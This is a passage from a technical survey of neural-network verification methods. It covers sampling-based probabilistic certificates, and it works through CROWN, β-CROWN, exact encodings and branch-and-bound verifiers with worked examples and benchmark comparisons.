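A box around the score differences avoids this loss. In the example, that box is the single value y₁ − y₂ = 1, which certifies class 1. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that, for any box of inputs, a continuous classifier always chooses class t, with no ties, if and only if the exact upper bound on yᵢ − yₜ is negative for every other class i. The box of differences may contain combinations that the network cannot produce, but these don't affect the result because the specification limits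 each difference separately. The result requires exact bounds, which can be as hard to compute as the verification problem is to solve.

### When ignoring the specification does no harm

An exact reachable set certifies every safe network because it contains only outputs the network can produce. When the safe set is convex, the convex hull of the reachable set certifies the same networks, because a linear safety level has the same minimum over both. When the safe set is not convex, as in the third ACAS Xu property, the hull may contain unsafe outputs even if the reachable set contains none.

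An approximate estimate is good enough if the network is safe by more than the estimate's slack. If every point of the estimate lies within Euclidean distance d of the reachable set, the slack is at most d‖a‖, whatever the direction of a. The smallest disc around the triangle has d = 1, so it certifies y₂ ≥ −t for any t ≥ 1. For a smaller positive t, the smallest certifying disc has radius (1 + t²)/(2t), which is 1.25 for t = 0.5 and 5.05 for t = 0.1. For t = 0, no disc works, because any disc that contains the bottom side of the triangle also contains points below it.

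Two of Anderson and Sojoudi's experiments illustrate the difference between wide and narrow margins. In their 2020 paper, they fitted ellipses to the outputs of a network with five inputs, hidden layers of 35 and 30 neurons, and two outputs. They aligned the ellipses with the sampled outputs. The worst safety level was 42.72 for an ellipse chosen only for safety and 42.48 for one chosen with more weight on small size. The 0.24 difference was negligible compared with the margin, and both ellipses certified the network.

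The later paper considers a system of ten connected nodes controlled by a neural network. Links between nodes fail at random, each with a probability of 0.2. Anderson and Sojoudi wanted to certify that the state of the first node would be at least −0.05 after 20 time steps, and they fitted discs to 581 sampled outcomes. The disc chosen only for safety had a worst safety level of 0.0058, which certified the system. A much smaller disc, chosen with heavy weight on size, had a level about 0.012 lower, at −0.0061, and could not certify it.

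A more flexible shape can reduce the slack. For example, the smallest ellipse certifies the triangle network for the limit y₂ ≥ −0.5, but the smallest disc does not.

Some extra flexibility is not always enough. The same ellipse fails to certify y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.5, although the disc certifies it. A polygon with sides in any direction can match the triangle exactly and certify both limits. With sampled outputs, however, its extra parameters require more samples. A simple shape can be enough if it has a side parallel to the edge of the safe set, as the box does for y₂ ≥ −0.5, but choosing a shape for that reason uses the specification.

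## Fitting the output estimate to the specification

A verifier that looks only for the smallest set around the outputs may pick one that extends into the unsafe region, even when another set around the same outputs does not. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore put the safety level into the program that chooses the set:

maximise r̂(θ) − λv(θ) subject to yⱼ ∈ h(θ) for j = 1, …, N.

- θ lists the parameters of the set, such as the centre and radius of a disc, and h(θ) is the set itself.
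- r̂(θ) is the worst safety level in the set.
- v(θ) is a size penalty, a nonnegative convex function that increases with the set's volume.
- λ ≥ 0 is the weight on size.

When λ = 0, the program optimizes only the certificate. As λ grows, it approaches Devonport and Arcak's program, which finds the smallest set containing the samples.

For a disc with centre c and radius r, the safety level at the centre is aᵀc + b, and it falls by at most r‖a‖ within the disc. If the penalty is the squared radius, the program becomes

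maximise aᵀc + b − r‖a‖ − λr² subject to ‖yⱼ − c‖ ≤ r for every j.

For discs around the triangle from the previous section, the solution certifies the network for λ up to about 0.27. At λ = 0, no finite disc attains the optimum.

### When the program is convex

The sample-size bound requires a convex program. Anderson and Sojoudi prove that three conditions are enough:

- Convex inequalities define the permitted parameters θ.
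- For each fixed output y, the requirement that y lie in h(θ) is a list of convex inequalities in θ.
- h is concave as a set-valued function. If θ lies between θ₁ and θ₂, every point of h(θ) is the corresponding weighted average of a point of h(θ₁) and a point of h(θ₂).

The third condition makes r̂ concave. The safety level of a weighted average of two points is the weighted average of their levels, so the worst level in h(θ) is at least the weighted average of the worst levels in h(θ₁) and h(θ₂).

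Discs meet the condition, because averaging two discs gives a disc with the average centre and the average radius, but the ellipsoids {y : ‖Ay − b‖ ≤ 1} in Devonport and Arcak's program do not. In one dimension, these ellipsoids are intervals from (b − 1)/A to (b + 1)/A. The parameters (A, b) = (1, 3) give [2, 4], and (3, 1) give [0, 0.67]. Their average, (2, 2), gives [0.5, 1.5], whose lower end is 0.5 rather than 1, the average of the two lower ends. Finding the smallest ellipsoid is a convex problem, but adding the safety level can therefore make it nonconvex. Fixing the ellipsoid's orientation and proportions, so that only its centre and scale can change, restores convexity.

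### Two guarantees from one set

If the program is convex and has a solution θ*, and N satisfies the earlier bound (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p), two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- The set h(θ*) is an ε-cover.
- A random output has a safety level of at least r̂(θ*) with probability at least 1 − ε.

The second statement follows from the first because every output in the set has a safety level of at least r̂(θ*). If r̂(θ*) is nonnegative, the network is certified for that ε.

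The samples used in the program must affect the shape only through the program itself. In their 2020 experiment with ellipses, Anderson and Sojoudi computed the orientation from the covariance of the same 291 outputs that they used in the program. The theorem for three parameters does not strictly cover this case. Computing the covariance from separate samples would avoid the problem.

The samples must also be independent draws from the distribution of inputs that the network will receive. If the inputs may follow any of q known distributions, the verifier can solve the program once for each, with δ/q in place of δ, and use the lowest of the q bounds.

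### Why the joint bound is never worse

Let θ₂ describe the two-step set, which has the smallest v of all sets of the chosen shape that contain the samples. It meets the constraints of the joint program, so the joint solution θ* scores at least as well:

r̂(θ*) − λv(θ*) ≥ r̂(θ₂) − λv(θ₂).

Moving the size terms to one side gives

r̂(θ*) ≥ r̂(θ₂) + λ(v(θ*) − v(θ₂)) ≥ r̂(θ₂).

The last step holds because v(θ*) cannot be smaller than v(θ₂). The joint bound is therefore at least as high as the two-step bound for the same shape, samples and size measure, for any λ.

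The improvement has a limit. The joint set contains every sample, so its worst safety level cannot exceed that of the least safe sample:

r̂(θ₂) ≤ r̂(θ*) ≤ minⱼ (aᵀyⱼ + b).

If the shape is a box and the specification limits a single output, the smallest box already extends only as far as the least safe sample, so all three values are equal and the joint program does not improve the bound. The comparison holds only within one family of shapes, so a disc fitted by the joint program can still give a worse bound than the smallest box.

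### Choosing the weight on size

Anderson and Sojoudi tried three weights on the ten-node system from the previous section, whose controller is a graph neural network. They used the same 581 simulated outcomes, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table also includes two other networks that they tested with ε = 0.1:

| System | No weight on size | Small weight | Large weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-network controller | 0.0058 | 0.0054 (λ = 1) | −0.0061 (λ = 100) |
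| Tanh network, two inputs | 0.423 | 0.419 (λ = 0.001) | −1.107 (λ = 1) |
| ReLU network, five inputs | 42.719 | 42.710 (λ = 0.0001) | 42.479 (λ = 1) |

On the controller, λ = 1 lowered the bound by only 0.0004 and gave a much smaller disc than λ = 0. The two-step disc would not have certified the system, because its bound cannot exceed the −0.0061 found at λ = 100.

A suitable value of λ may differ between networks. For example, λ = 1 certifies the controller but not the tanh network. This is partly because λ depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all outputs and the specification's limit by ten multiplies the safety level by ten but the squared radius by 100, so λ must be ten times smaller to have the same effect.

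Users can try several weights on the same samples with a small loss of confidence. The solution for each weight satisfies its guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ, so by the union bound the solutions for three weights all satisfy theirs with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

### Half-spaces and plain testing

If nobody needs to know where the outputs lie, the set can be a half-space. Its edge must be parallel to the edge of the safe set, because otherwise it contains outputs with arbitrarily low safety levels. The remaining candidates are the half-spaces {y : aᵀy + b ≥ r}. Such a half-space contains all samples exactly when r is no greater than any sampled safety level, so the best choice is

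r = minⱼ (aᵀyⱼ + b).

The program therefore needs no solver. A verifier runs the network on N random inputs and reports the smallest safety level. This equals the upper limit derived above, so no other shape can give a better bound from the same samples. Large discs can come arbitrarily close to this limit, so the controller's 0.0058 is the lowest safety level among the 581 outcomes, apart from solver error.

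Only the number r is free, so p = 1, and the general formula requires 251 samples when ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Plain testing, which is the holdout method applied to the safe set, needs only 110 samples if all of them are safe. The smallest of 110 sampled levels is also a valid lower bound, for the same reason that the largest of 110 scores gave 90% coverage in conformal prediction.

Anderson and Sojoudi compared their half-space method with a test from 2004 that assumes a uniform prior distribution for the probability of failure. Both methods certified the same share of images in every setting. They must do so when given the same samples, because each certifies an image exactly when every sample is safe. The half-space method also reports a margin, but a plain test can report one too if it records the lowest safety level.

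Plain testing has another advantage when a few outputs are unsafe. The joint program must include every sample, so a single unsafe sample makes its bound negative. Suppose 1% of random outputs are unsafe and the user tolerates 10%. The chance that 291 samples include no unsafe output is only about 5%, so the joint program usually fails. A test that counts failures can accept up to nine unsafe outputs among 291 at the same confidence, so it would certify this network more than 99.9% of the time.

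Fitting a disc or an ellipse is therefore worthwhile only if the user also wants to know where the outputs lie.

### Comparison with PROVEN on digit images

PROVEN, a method from 2019, finds a linear function of the input that does not exceed the safety level anywhere in the input box, then bounds how often random noise can make this function low. It does this without sampling, and its bounds hold with certainty.

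Anderson and Sojoudi compared it with the half-space method on networks that classify MNIST digits. They added uniform noise to ten random images and measured the margin of the correct class over a randomly chosen rival. The table gives the average lower bounds for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, with ε = 0.001 and 25,026 samples:

| Noise radius per pixel | PROVEN | Smallest sampled level |
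|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 0.024 | 44.14 | 35.97 |
| 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 0.5 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

PROVEN's bound was higher at the two smallest radii, but its lead is hard to explain. If 68.87 is a valid bound, at most 0.1% of the noisy images fall below it, so the minimum of 101 samples should usually lie above it. But the average minimum of 101 samples at this radius was 37.12. The methods may have used different random images or rival classes, so the size of PROVEN's lead is doubtful. Such a difference could not explain the gap at radius 0.1.

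At larger radii, PROVEN's linear function becomes a poor approximation of the network. In a test on linear classifiers, the two methods gave similar bounds and certified the same noise radii, which supports this explanation.

**Certificates beyond the adversarial radius.** The sampling method also certified two small networks, with two and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, at radius 0.1 and ε = 0.001. The average bounds were 10.25 and 12.57, and all ten images passed. However, an exact method shows that adversarial inputs, which change the predicted class, exist for these networks at an average radius of about 0.07. The certificates are therefore correct for random noise but give no protection against an attacker who chooses the input.

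The difference is large because an attacker can change every pixel in the most harmful direction, while random changes mostly cancel. If the margin is a linear function of 784 pixels with weights of equal size w, an attacker with radius ρ can lower it by 784wρ. Uniform noise within the same radius changes it with a standard deviation of √(784/3)·wρ, or about 16wρ, so the attack equals about 48 standard deviations of the noise.

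DeepPAC, another sampling method, fits a linear function to the sampled margins instead of taking their minimum, which requires more parameters and therefore more samples. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and ten classes, its formula requires 141,551 samples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 251 for the half-space method. On a small network with two inputs, the two methods gave similar bounds when the noise was small, but at radius 0.4 only the half-space method certified the network on average.

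Linear bounds can also make sampling faster on deep networks. Anderson and Sojoudi keep the first few layers and replace the rest with a linear function that never exceeds the safety level. On random networks with up to 25 layers, this cut the sampling time by a factor of nearly 100 and lowered the bound only slightly.

### Several inequalities at once

For a specification with k inequalities, Anderson and Sojoudi solve one program per inequality, using separate samples for each and replacing ε and δ with ε/k and δ/k. By the union bound, the intersection of the k resulting sets is an ε-cover with probability at least 1 − δ.

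They tried this on the controller with the added requirement that the first node's state be at most 0. Each of the two inequalities needed 1,217 samples. The discs certified both inequalities for λ = 0 and λ = 1 but neither for λ = 100. The intersection was in a sense looser at λ = 100 than at λ = 1, because with a large weight on size both programs return nearly the same small disc, and intersecting the two discs removes little. With a smaller weight, the discs move away from opposite limits and overlap in a narrower region.

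The total number of samples grows roughly with k². A digit classifier has nine inequalities. With half-spaces, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each of the nine programs needs 2,648 samples, for a total of 23,832.

Most of this added work can be avoided by using only the lowest of the k safety levels at each output, which is nonnegative exactly when the output meets the whole specification. Taking the minimum of this value over the samples requires the same 110 samples as before, however many inequalities there are. A user who also wants localisation can fit one disc and maximise its lowest safety level across all k inequalities, which is still a convex problem. However, the disc must then fit inside the whole safe set, which is difficult if the set is narrow.

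### SAVER and the signed distance

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python toolbox that reduces a specification to one number for safe sets of any shape. It uses the signed distance from an output to the edge of the safe set, which is negative if the output is inside.

SAVER runs the network on random inputs and computes θ, the largest signed distance from the sampled outputs to the safe set. If θ is zero or negative, every sample is safe and the specification holds with the required probability. If θ is positive, the safe set would have to grow by θ to contain all samples. For a single inequality with ‖a‖ = 1, the signed distance is minus the safety level, so the method reduces to the half-space method.

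The toolbox also offers a method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of signed distances can be from the true one. An error of at most t with confidence 1 − δ requires ln(2/δ)/(2t²) samples. Because t is squared, this method needs many more samples when the permitted failure probability is small. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues compare the two on three examples with δ = 0.001:

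| Example | Required probability | Samples with DKW | Samples with scenario optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with heavy-tailed inputs | 99.9% | 3,800,452 | 12,510 |
| Digit classifier with noisy pixels | 99% | 38,005 | 1,251 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 90% | 381 | 126 |

In the first example, the safe set was a disc of radius 20,000, and both methods certified the network. Each method then shrank the disc as far as the samples allowed, to a radius of about 16,221 with scenario optimisation and 767 with DKW. The two discs have different guarantees. The DKW disc contains 99.9% of the observed outputs, but its true coverage may be only 99.8% because the permitted error is 0.1 percentage points.

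The digit classifier failed its specification, which required an image of a 7 to still be classified as a 7. But the published inequalities require the score for 7 to be the lowest instead of the highest. If the code contains the same reversal, the failure doesn't show whether the classifier meets the intended specification.

The aircraft example uses TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from camera images of the runway. The aircraft started five metres from the centreline and had to be within one metre of it after travelling 100 metres. With noisy images, the probability of meeting this requirement was below 90%. The limit would have to increase by 1.25 metres according to scenario optimisation, or by 0.9 metres according to DKW. The DKW error here is ten percentage points, so the 0.9-metre increase guarantees only an 80% probability of meeting the relaxed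 limit.

### Bounding the probability of safety

Sampling takes a lot of computation when failures must be extremely rare. Showing that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 11.5 billion safe samples at δ = 10⁻⁵. Several newer methods instead analyse the network to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes such bounds and refines them step by step.

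Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples only to decide where to split the input set. Their method works as follows for normally distributed inputs:

1. Start with a box that contains almost all of the input probability.
2. Take the unsettled box with the highest probability and run the network on random inputs from it. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, favour samples whose outputs lie near the edge of the safe set.
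3. Fit a regression tree to the samples. The tree cuts the box into smaller boxes, roughly along the line between safe and unsafe inputs.
4. Enclose each smaller box's outputs with CROWN, which bounds a network by linear functions. Label the box safe, unsafe or unsettled, and return to step 2.

The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. A bad sample can make the cuts inefficient, but both bounds still hold.

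On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the two bounds was 0.015 to 0.076, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar, a probabilistic version of star sets. A simpler branch-and-bound method, which halves the longest side of each box, did not finish within two hours on any of them. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, so some results gave little information about safety. Sampling could estimate the same probabilities to within 0.01 at 99.9% confidence from 38,005 runs. Li and colleagues' bounds are certain, unlike sampling estimates, but they are still far too loose to confirm a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

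*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on whether a ReLU node is active or inactive instead of splitting the input set. It uses linear bounds to bound the probability that an input belongs to a given branch and gives a safe output, then adds these probability bounds over all branches to bound the overall probability of a safe output. Once every node has a fixed state, the bounds are exact, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

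The table shows the share of problems that each method settled within 120 seconds, for a required probability of 0.95. For BaB-prob, it gives the better of two splitting rules:

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, six hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
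| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Boetius and colleagues' method splits the input set, which works well with five inputs but poorly with hundreds.

BaB-prob's results in these experiments were not certain either, because Wang and Tsiotras estimated the branch probabilities by sampling. Computing them exactly took too long. The confidence was above 1 − 10⁻⁴ on nearly all problems. If 180 samples are all safe, plain testing can establish with the same confidence that the safety probability is at least 0.95. For this kind of question, BaB-prob offers little advantage over testing unless it computes the branch probabilities exactly.

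Other methods combine sampling with analysis. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari) estimates the ranges of intermediate layers from samples and uses them to tighten linear bounds on the output. The tighter bounds are more useful but only probabilistically sound. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses probability boxes, which place upper and lower limits on a distribution function. These can describe inputs whose distribution is only partly known, where ordinary sampling has no single distribution to draw from.

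## Verifying the specification directly

Sampling can bound how often a network fails. To rule out failure for every input, a direct verifier searches for a nonnegative lower bound on the safety level, without first computing the reachable set.

### The specification as a last layer

Suppose the last layer computes the outputs y = Wh + c from the hidden values h. The safety level is then

aᵀy + b = (aᵀW)h + (aᵀc + b),

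which is also a linear function of h. A verifier can therefore replace the last layer with one whose only output is the safety level. To compare class k with class j, it subtracts row j of W from row k. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, point out that this gives a better bound than treating the two scores separately.

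For example, take a classifier with two inputs between −1 and 1, three hidden neurons and three scores:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₁)

y₁ = 2h₃ + 2.5, y₂ = 2h₃ + h₁ + h₂, y₃ = h₁ + h₂

The specification requires class 1 to score highest. The exact range of y₁ is [2.5, 4.5] and that of y₂ is [0, 4], so separate ranges cannot prove that class 1 beats class 2. Subtracting the rows gives

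y₁ − y₂ = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The term 2h₃ raises both scores equally, so it cancels in their difference. Since h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, the score for class 1 is always higher by at least 0.5. The remaining task is to prove this kind of bound without knowing the answer in advance.

### Backward bounds with CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues' method, CROWN, works backwards from the safety level to the inputs. It needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z of each hidden neuron. If z can take both signs, CROWN places the ReLU between two lines:

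αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle that approximate star sets use. CROWN then proceeds as follows:

1. Write the safety level as a linear function of the last hidden layer's values.
2. Replace each value with its lower line if its coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative. The new function never exceeds the safety level.
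3. Substitute the linear map that produced z, which gives a function of the previous layer's values. Repeat step 2 until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting function gᵀx + c over the input set. For a box of radius δ around x₀, the minimum is gᵀx₀ − δ Σᵢ|gᵢ| + c.

In the example, the inputs of the first two neurons lie in [−2, 2], so their upper lines are ½(z + 2). Both neurons have the coefficient −1 in y₁ − y₂, and the lower bound is

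2.5 − ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − ½(x₁ − x₂ + 2) = 0.5 − x₁.

Its lowest value is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. Separate intervals for h₁ and h₂ would give a lower bound of only −1.5, because the x₂ terms would not cancel. CROWN's bound is better but still doesn't certify the network.

CROWN finds l and u by the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output. These bounds don't depend on the specification, so even a direct verifier does some localisation inside the network. CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. On a network with more than 10,000 neurons, it took about a minute on one processor core.

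### Tuning the slopes

The comparison with class 3 leaves CROWN a choice. The margin is y₁ − y₃ = 2.5 + 2h₃ − h₁ − h₂. Because h₃ has a positive coefficient, its lower line αx₁ enters the bound:

0.5 + (2α − 1)x₁.

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Here this rule gives α = 1 and a lower bound of −0.5. With α = ½, x₁ disappears and the lower bound is 0.5, which proves that class 1 beats class 3. The area rule ignores the specification, even though the best slope depends on it. Choosing an output set by its volume has the same weakness.

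The rule still improved on an earlier method that made the two lines parallel, certifying perturbations 19% to 26% larger on large ReLU networks. Later verifiers adjust the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound, a technique called α-CROWN. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so they can stop the ascent at any point.

### Using the conditions of a split

A verifier can also split the problem into two cases, one with a neuron active and one with it inactive. If it splits on the third neuron, the active case has h₃ = x₁ and the bound becomes 0.5 + x₁. CROWN minimises this bound over the whole box and gets −0.5 at x₁ = −1, even though the active case contains only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.

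Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, make the bound use this condition. They subtract βz for an active neuron and add βz for an inactive one, with β ≥ 0. Neither change can raise the bound at an input that belongs to the case, so the result remains valid there. In the active case the bound is now

0.5 + (1 − β)x₁,

and β = 1 raises its minimum from −0.5 to 0.5.

This method gives the same bound as a linear program based on the triangles when α and β are optimal and l and u are fixed. It needs no linear-programming solver and runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). It can also detect cases whose conditions contradict each other, because increasing β then raises the bound without limit. CROWN alone cannot detect such cases, so splitting neurons gives a complete verifier with β-CROWN but not with CROWN.

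Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an older verifier on 100 properties of an image classifier. The older verifier solves a linear program for each case, and both used the same rule for choosing neurons. The older verifier took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6%, although it examined about 510,000 cases per property, compared with 1,021 for the older verifier. The older verifier's times come from its developers, so part of the difference may be due to hardware.

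### Exact encodings

Other direct verifiers hand the whole question to an exact solver. A mixed-integer program describes each ReLU that can take both signs with a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These inequalities force h = z when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. The solver minimises the safety level subject to these constraints and the network's linear equations.

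The solver first allows d to take any value between 0 and 1, which turns each ReLU back into its triangle. For y₁ − y₂, one solution of this relaxed problem is x = (1, 0) with d = ¾ for both neurons and a safety level of −0.5. The solver then fixes one neuron's d at 0 in one problem and at 1 in another, and solves both. The closer l and u are, the smaller the triangles, so the solver has fewer cases to examine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on the methods above, uses this encoding on smaller networks with bounds from α-CROWN.

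Logical encodings express verification as a search for an input that satisfies all the network's equations and gives an unsafe output. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Its assignment of values may temporarily violate some of the ReLU equations h = max(0, z), which it repairs one at a time. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits that ReLU into its active and inactive cases. Marabou, its successor, adds stronger bound tightening and can divide the search among processors.

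NeuralSAT represents the state of each ReLU by a true-or-false variable. It chooses states one after another and uses bounds on the network to check whether an unsafe output is still possible. If not, it records the conflicting combination as a new clause so that it never tries that combination again. In the search for an input with y₁ < y₂, bounds show that the first neuron cannot be inactive, so NeuralSAT can learn the clause "neuron 1 is active". It then rules out both states of the second neuron, which proves that class 2 never scores higher than class 1. On larger networks, a clause learned in one part of the search can exclude cases in another.

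### Branch and bound, step by step

Most leading verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting:

1. Take an unsettled subproblem, starting with the full input set, and compute a lower bound on the safety level.
2. If the bound is nonnegative, this subproblem is safe and needs no more work.
3. Otherwise, run the network on promising inputs, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If any output is unsafe, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
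4. If no counterexample turns up, split an input range or a neuron and add both parts to the list.
5. When the list is empty, report that the network is safe.

For y₁ − y₂, the first bound is −0.5, and one input where it is lowest is (1, 0). The true margin there is 0.5, so the input is not a counterexample and the verifier has to split. The table shows two ways to finish the proof:

| Neuron splits | Bound | Input splits | Bound |
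|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 | No split | −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 0.5 | x₁ from −1 to 0 | 1.17 |
| Neuron 1 active | −0.5 | x₁ from 0 to 1 | −0.17 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 0.5 | x₁ from 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both active | 0.5 | x₁ from 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 |

If the constant in y₁ were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the margin at (1, 0) would be −0.5, and the verifier would report a counterexample without splitting.

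The choice of which neuron to split affects how many subproblems follow. One common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound. Another, filtered smart branching, uses such estimates to select the best few candidates, then computes the actual bounds for those splits. On the image classifier above, filtered smart branching reduced β-CROWN's average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

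### Discarding inputs that are already safe

The lower bound 0.5 − x₁ does not prove safety over the whole box, but it is nonnegative wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, so those inputs are safe. Only inputs with x₁ from 0.5 to 1 remain. Recomputing the lower bound over this smaller box gives 0.1, which completes the proof without a split.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) turns this idea into two procedures. One of them, *relaxed clipping*, finds the smallest box that contains all unsettled inputs and recomputes the hidden-layer bounds on it. When there is one linear condition, a short formula gives each new limit of the box. If the box is split, both parts can reuse the linear condition from the previous step.

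*Complete clipping* also uses the exact sloping edge of the unsettled region. For each selected neuron, it minimises a linear bound over the inputs that satisfy the condition. With one condition, this only requires finding a single multiplier, which takes little more computation than sorting a list. With several conditions, the procedure adjusts one multiplier at a time. It took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver stopped after ten steps, with similar accuracy.

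The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for α,β-CROWN with and without clipping:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed, after splitting | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Networks for computer systems | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

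Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, 96% fewer on the controllers. But each subproblem takes longer, and on the last benchmark it took much longer in total than the original verifier. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, possibly on different hardware, so the subproblem counts are a more reliable comparison.

Complete clipping matters most on very hard problems. In one stability proof for a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger set of states, only the run with complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and 1.5 billion subproblems.

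### Changing the order of the search

Ordinary branch and bound often handles subproblems in the order in which it creates them. Oliva, the tool presented in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), starts with those most likely to contain a counterexample. It ranks them by how negative the bound is and how many splits led to the subproblem. The number of splits matters because the bound contains less approximation error after more splits, so a negative value is more likely to indicate a real violation. One version of Oliva always follows this order, while the other sometimes chooses a less promising subproblem, especially early on, in case the order is misleading.

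The new order can help only if the network is unsafe, because a proof of safety has to settle every subproblem, whatever the order. The first version was up to 81 times faster than the same verifier without the new order. The median speedup was 2.2, but on one problem the tool took about 50 times as long.

Comparisons with α,β-CROWN give conflicting results. In Zhang, Bandara and colleagues' tests, the first version of Oliva solved 539 of 690 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 307. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, tested both tools on 500 problems for the same five networks:

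| Tool | Proved safe | Found unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, gradient version | 373 | 12 |

Here α,β-CROWN solved more problems in total, although Oliva found far more counterexamples. The choice of problems probably explains much of the conflict. Both papers describe machines with eight processor cores and mention no GPU, so their results may understate the speed of α,β-CROWN, which its developers designed for GPUs.

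Ren and colleagues designed their tool, BMiner, to avoid computing bounds that will fail to prove the specification. As a verifier adds splits along one path of the search, the bound usually rises until it becomes positive, at a point they call the verdict boundary. BMiner adds several splits at once and then searches backwards for this boundary, instead of computing a bound after every split. It still has to check the opposite case of each split along the path so that the proof covers every input.

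The gradient version predicts the boundary from the bounds so far. If the bound is −2 at the start and −1.2 after four splits, it has risen by 0.2 per split, so the tool next tries ten splits. Across the five networks, this version reduced the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN. In the worst case it took 16.7% longer, because it overshot the boundary and had to go back. A simpler version, which doubles the number of added splits each time, saved only about 4% of the time on most networks.

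The bound doesn't always rise, because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes after each split. On four of the five networks, the bound never decreased along 97% to 99% of paths, but on the fifth this was true of only 72%. A decrease can make the search less efficient, but the proof remains valid.

### Working back from unsafe outputs

Reachability methods can use the specification in a similar way. CORA, Koller and colleagues' tool, does so through the coefficients that its input and output zonotopes share.

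In the example, class 1 fails to beat class 2 only if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. The zonotope gives

h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + 1 + ½η₁ + ½η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ lie between −1 and 1 and account for the approximation. The two error terms add at most 1, so an unsafe output requires x₁ ≥ 0.5. CORA can discard all other inputs and compute a new zonotope for the rest. On this smaller set, h₁ + h₂ is at most 2.4, so no unsafe output remains and the network is safe. The cut at 0.5 is the same one that Clip-and-Verify makes from CROWN's backward bound.

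For a general unsafe set {y : Ay ≤ b}, let the output zonotope have centre c, generators G for the input coefficients ξ, and generators E for the approximation errors. Every unsafe input then satisfies

AGξ ≤ b − Ac + |AE|1,

where |AE|1 is the vector of row sums of |AE|. CORA applies this condition repeatedly and splits the set if parts of it remain unsettled. It needs only matrix operations, which run quickly on GPUs.

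The final zonotope no longer encloses the reachable set. In the example, it contains only sums h₁ + h₂ from 0.8 to 2.4, although the network also produces sums down to 0. This lets CORA decide safety sooner, but it no longer localises the reachable set.

Koller and colleagues measured the effect by switching this refinement on and off:

| | ACAS Xu, off | ACAS Xu, on | Sentence classifiers, off | Sentence classifiers, on |
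|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
| Longest verification time | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
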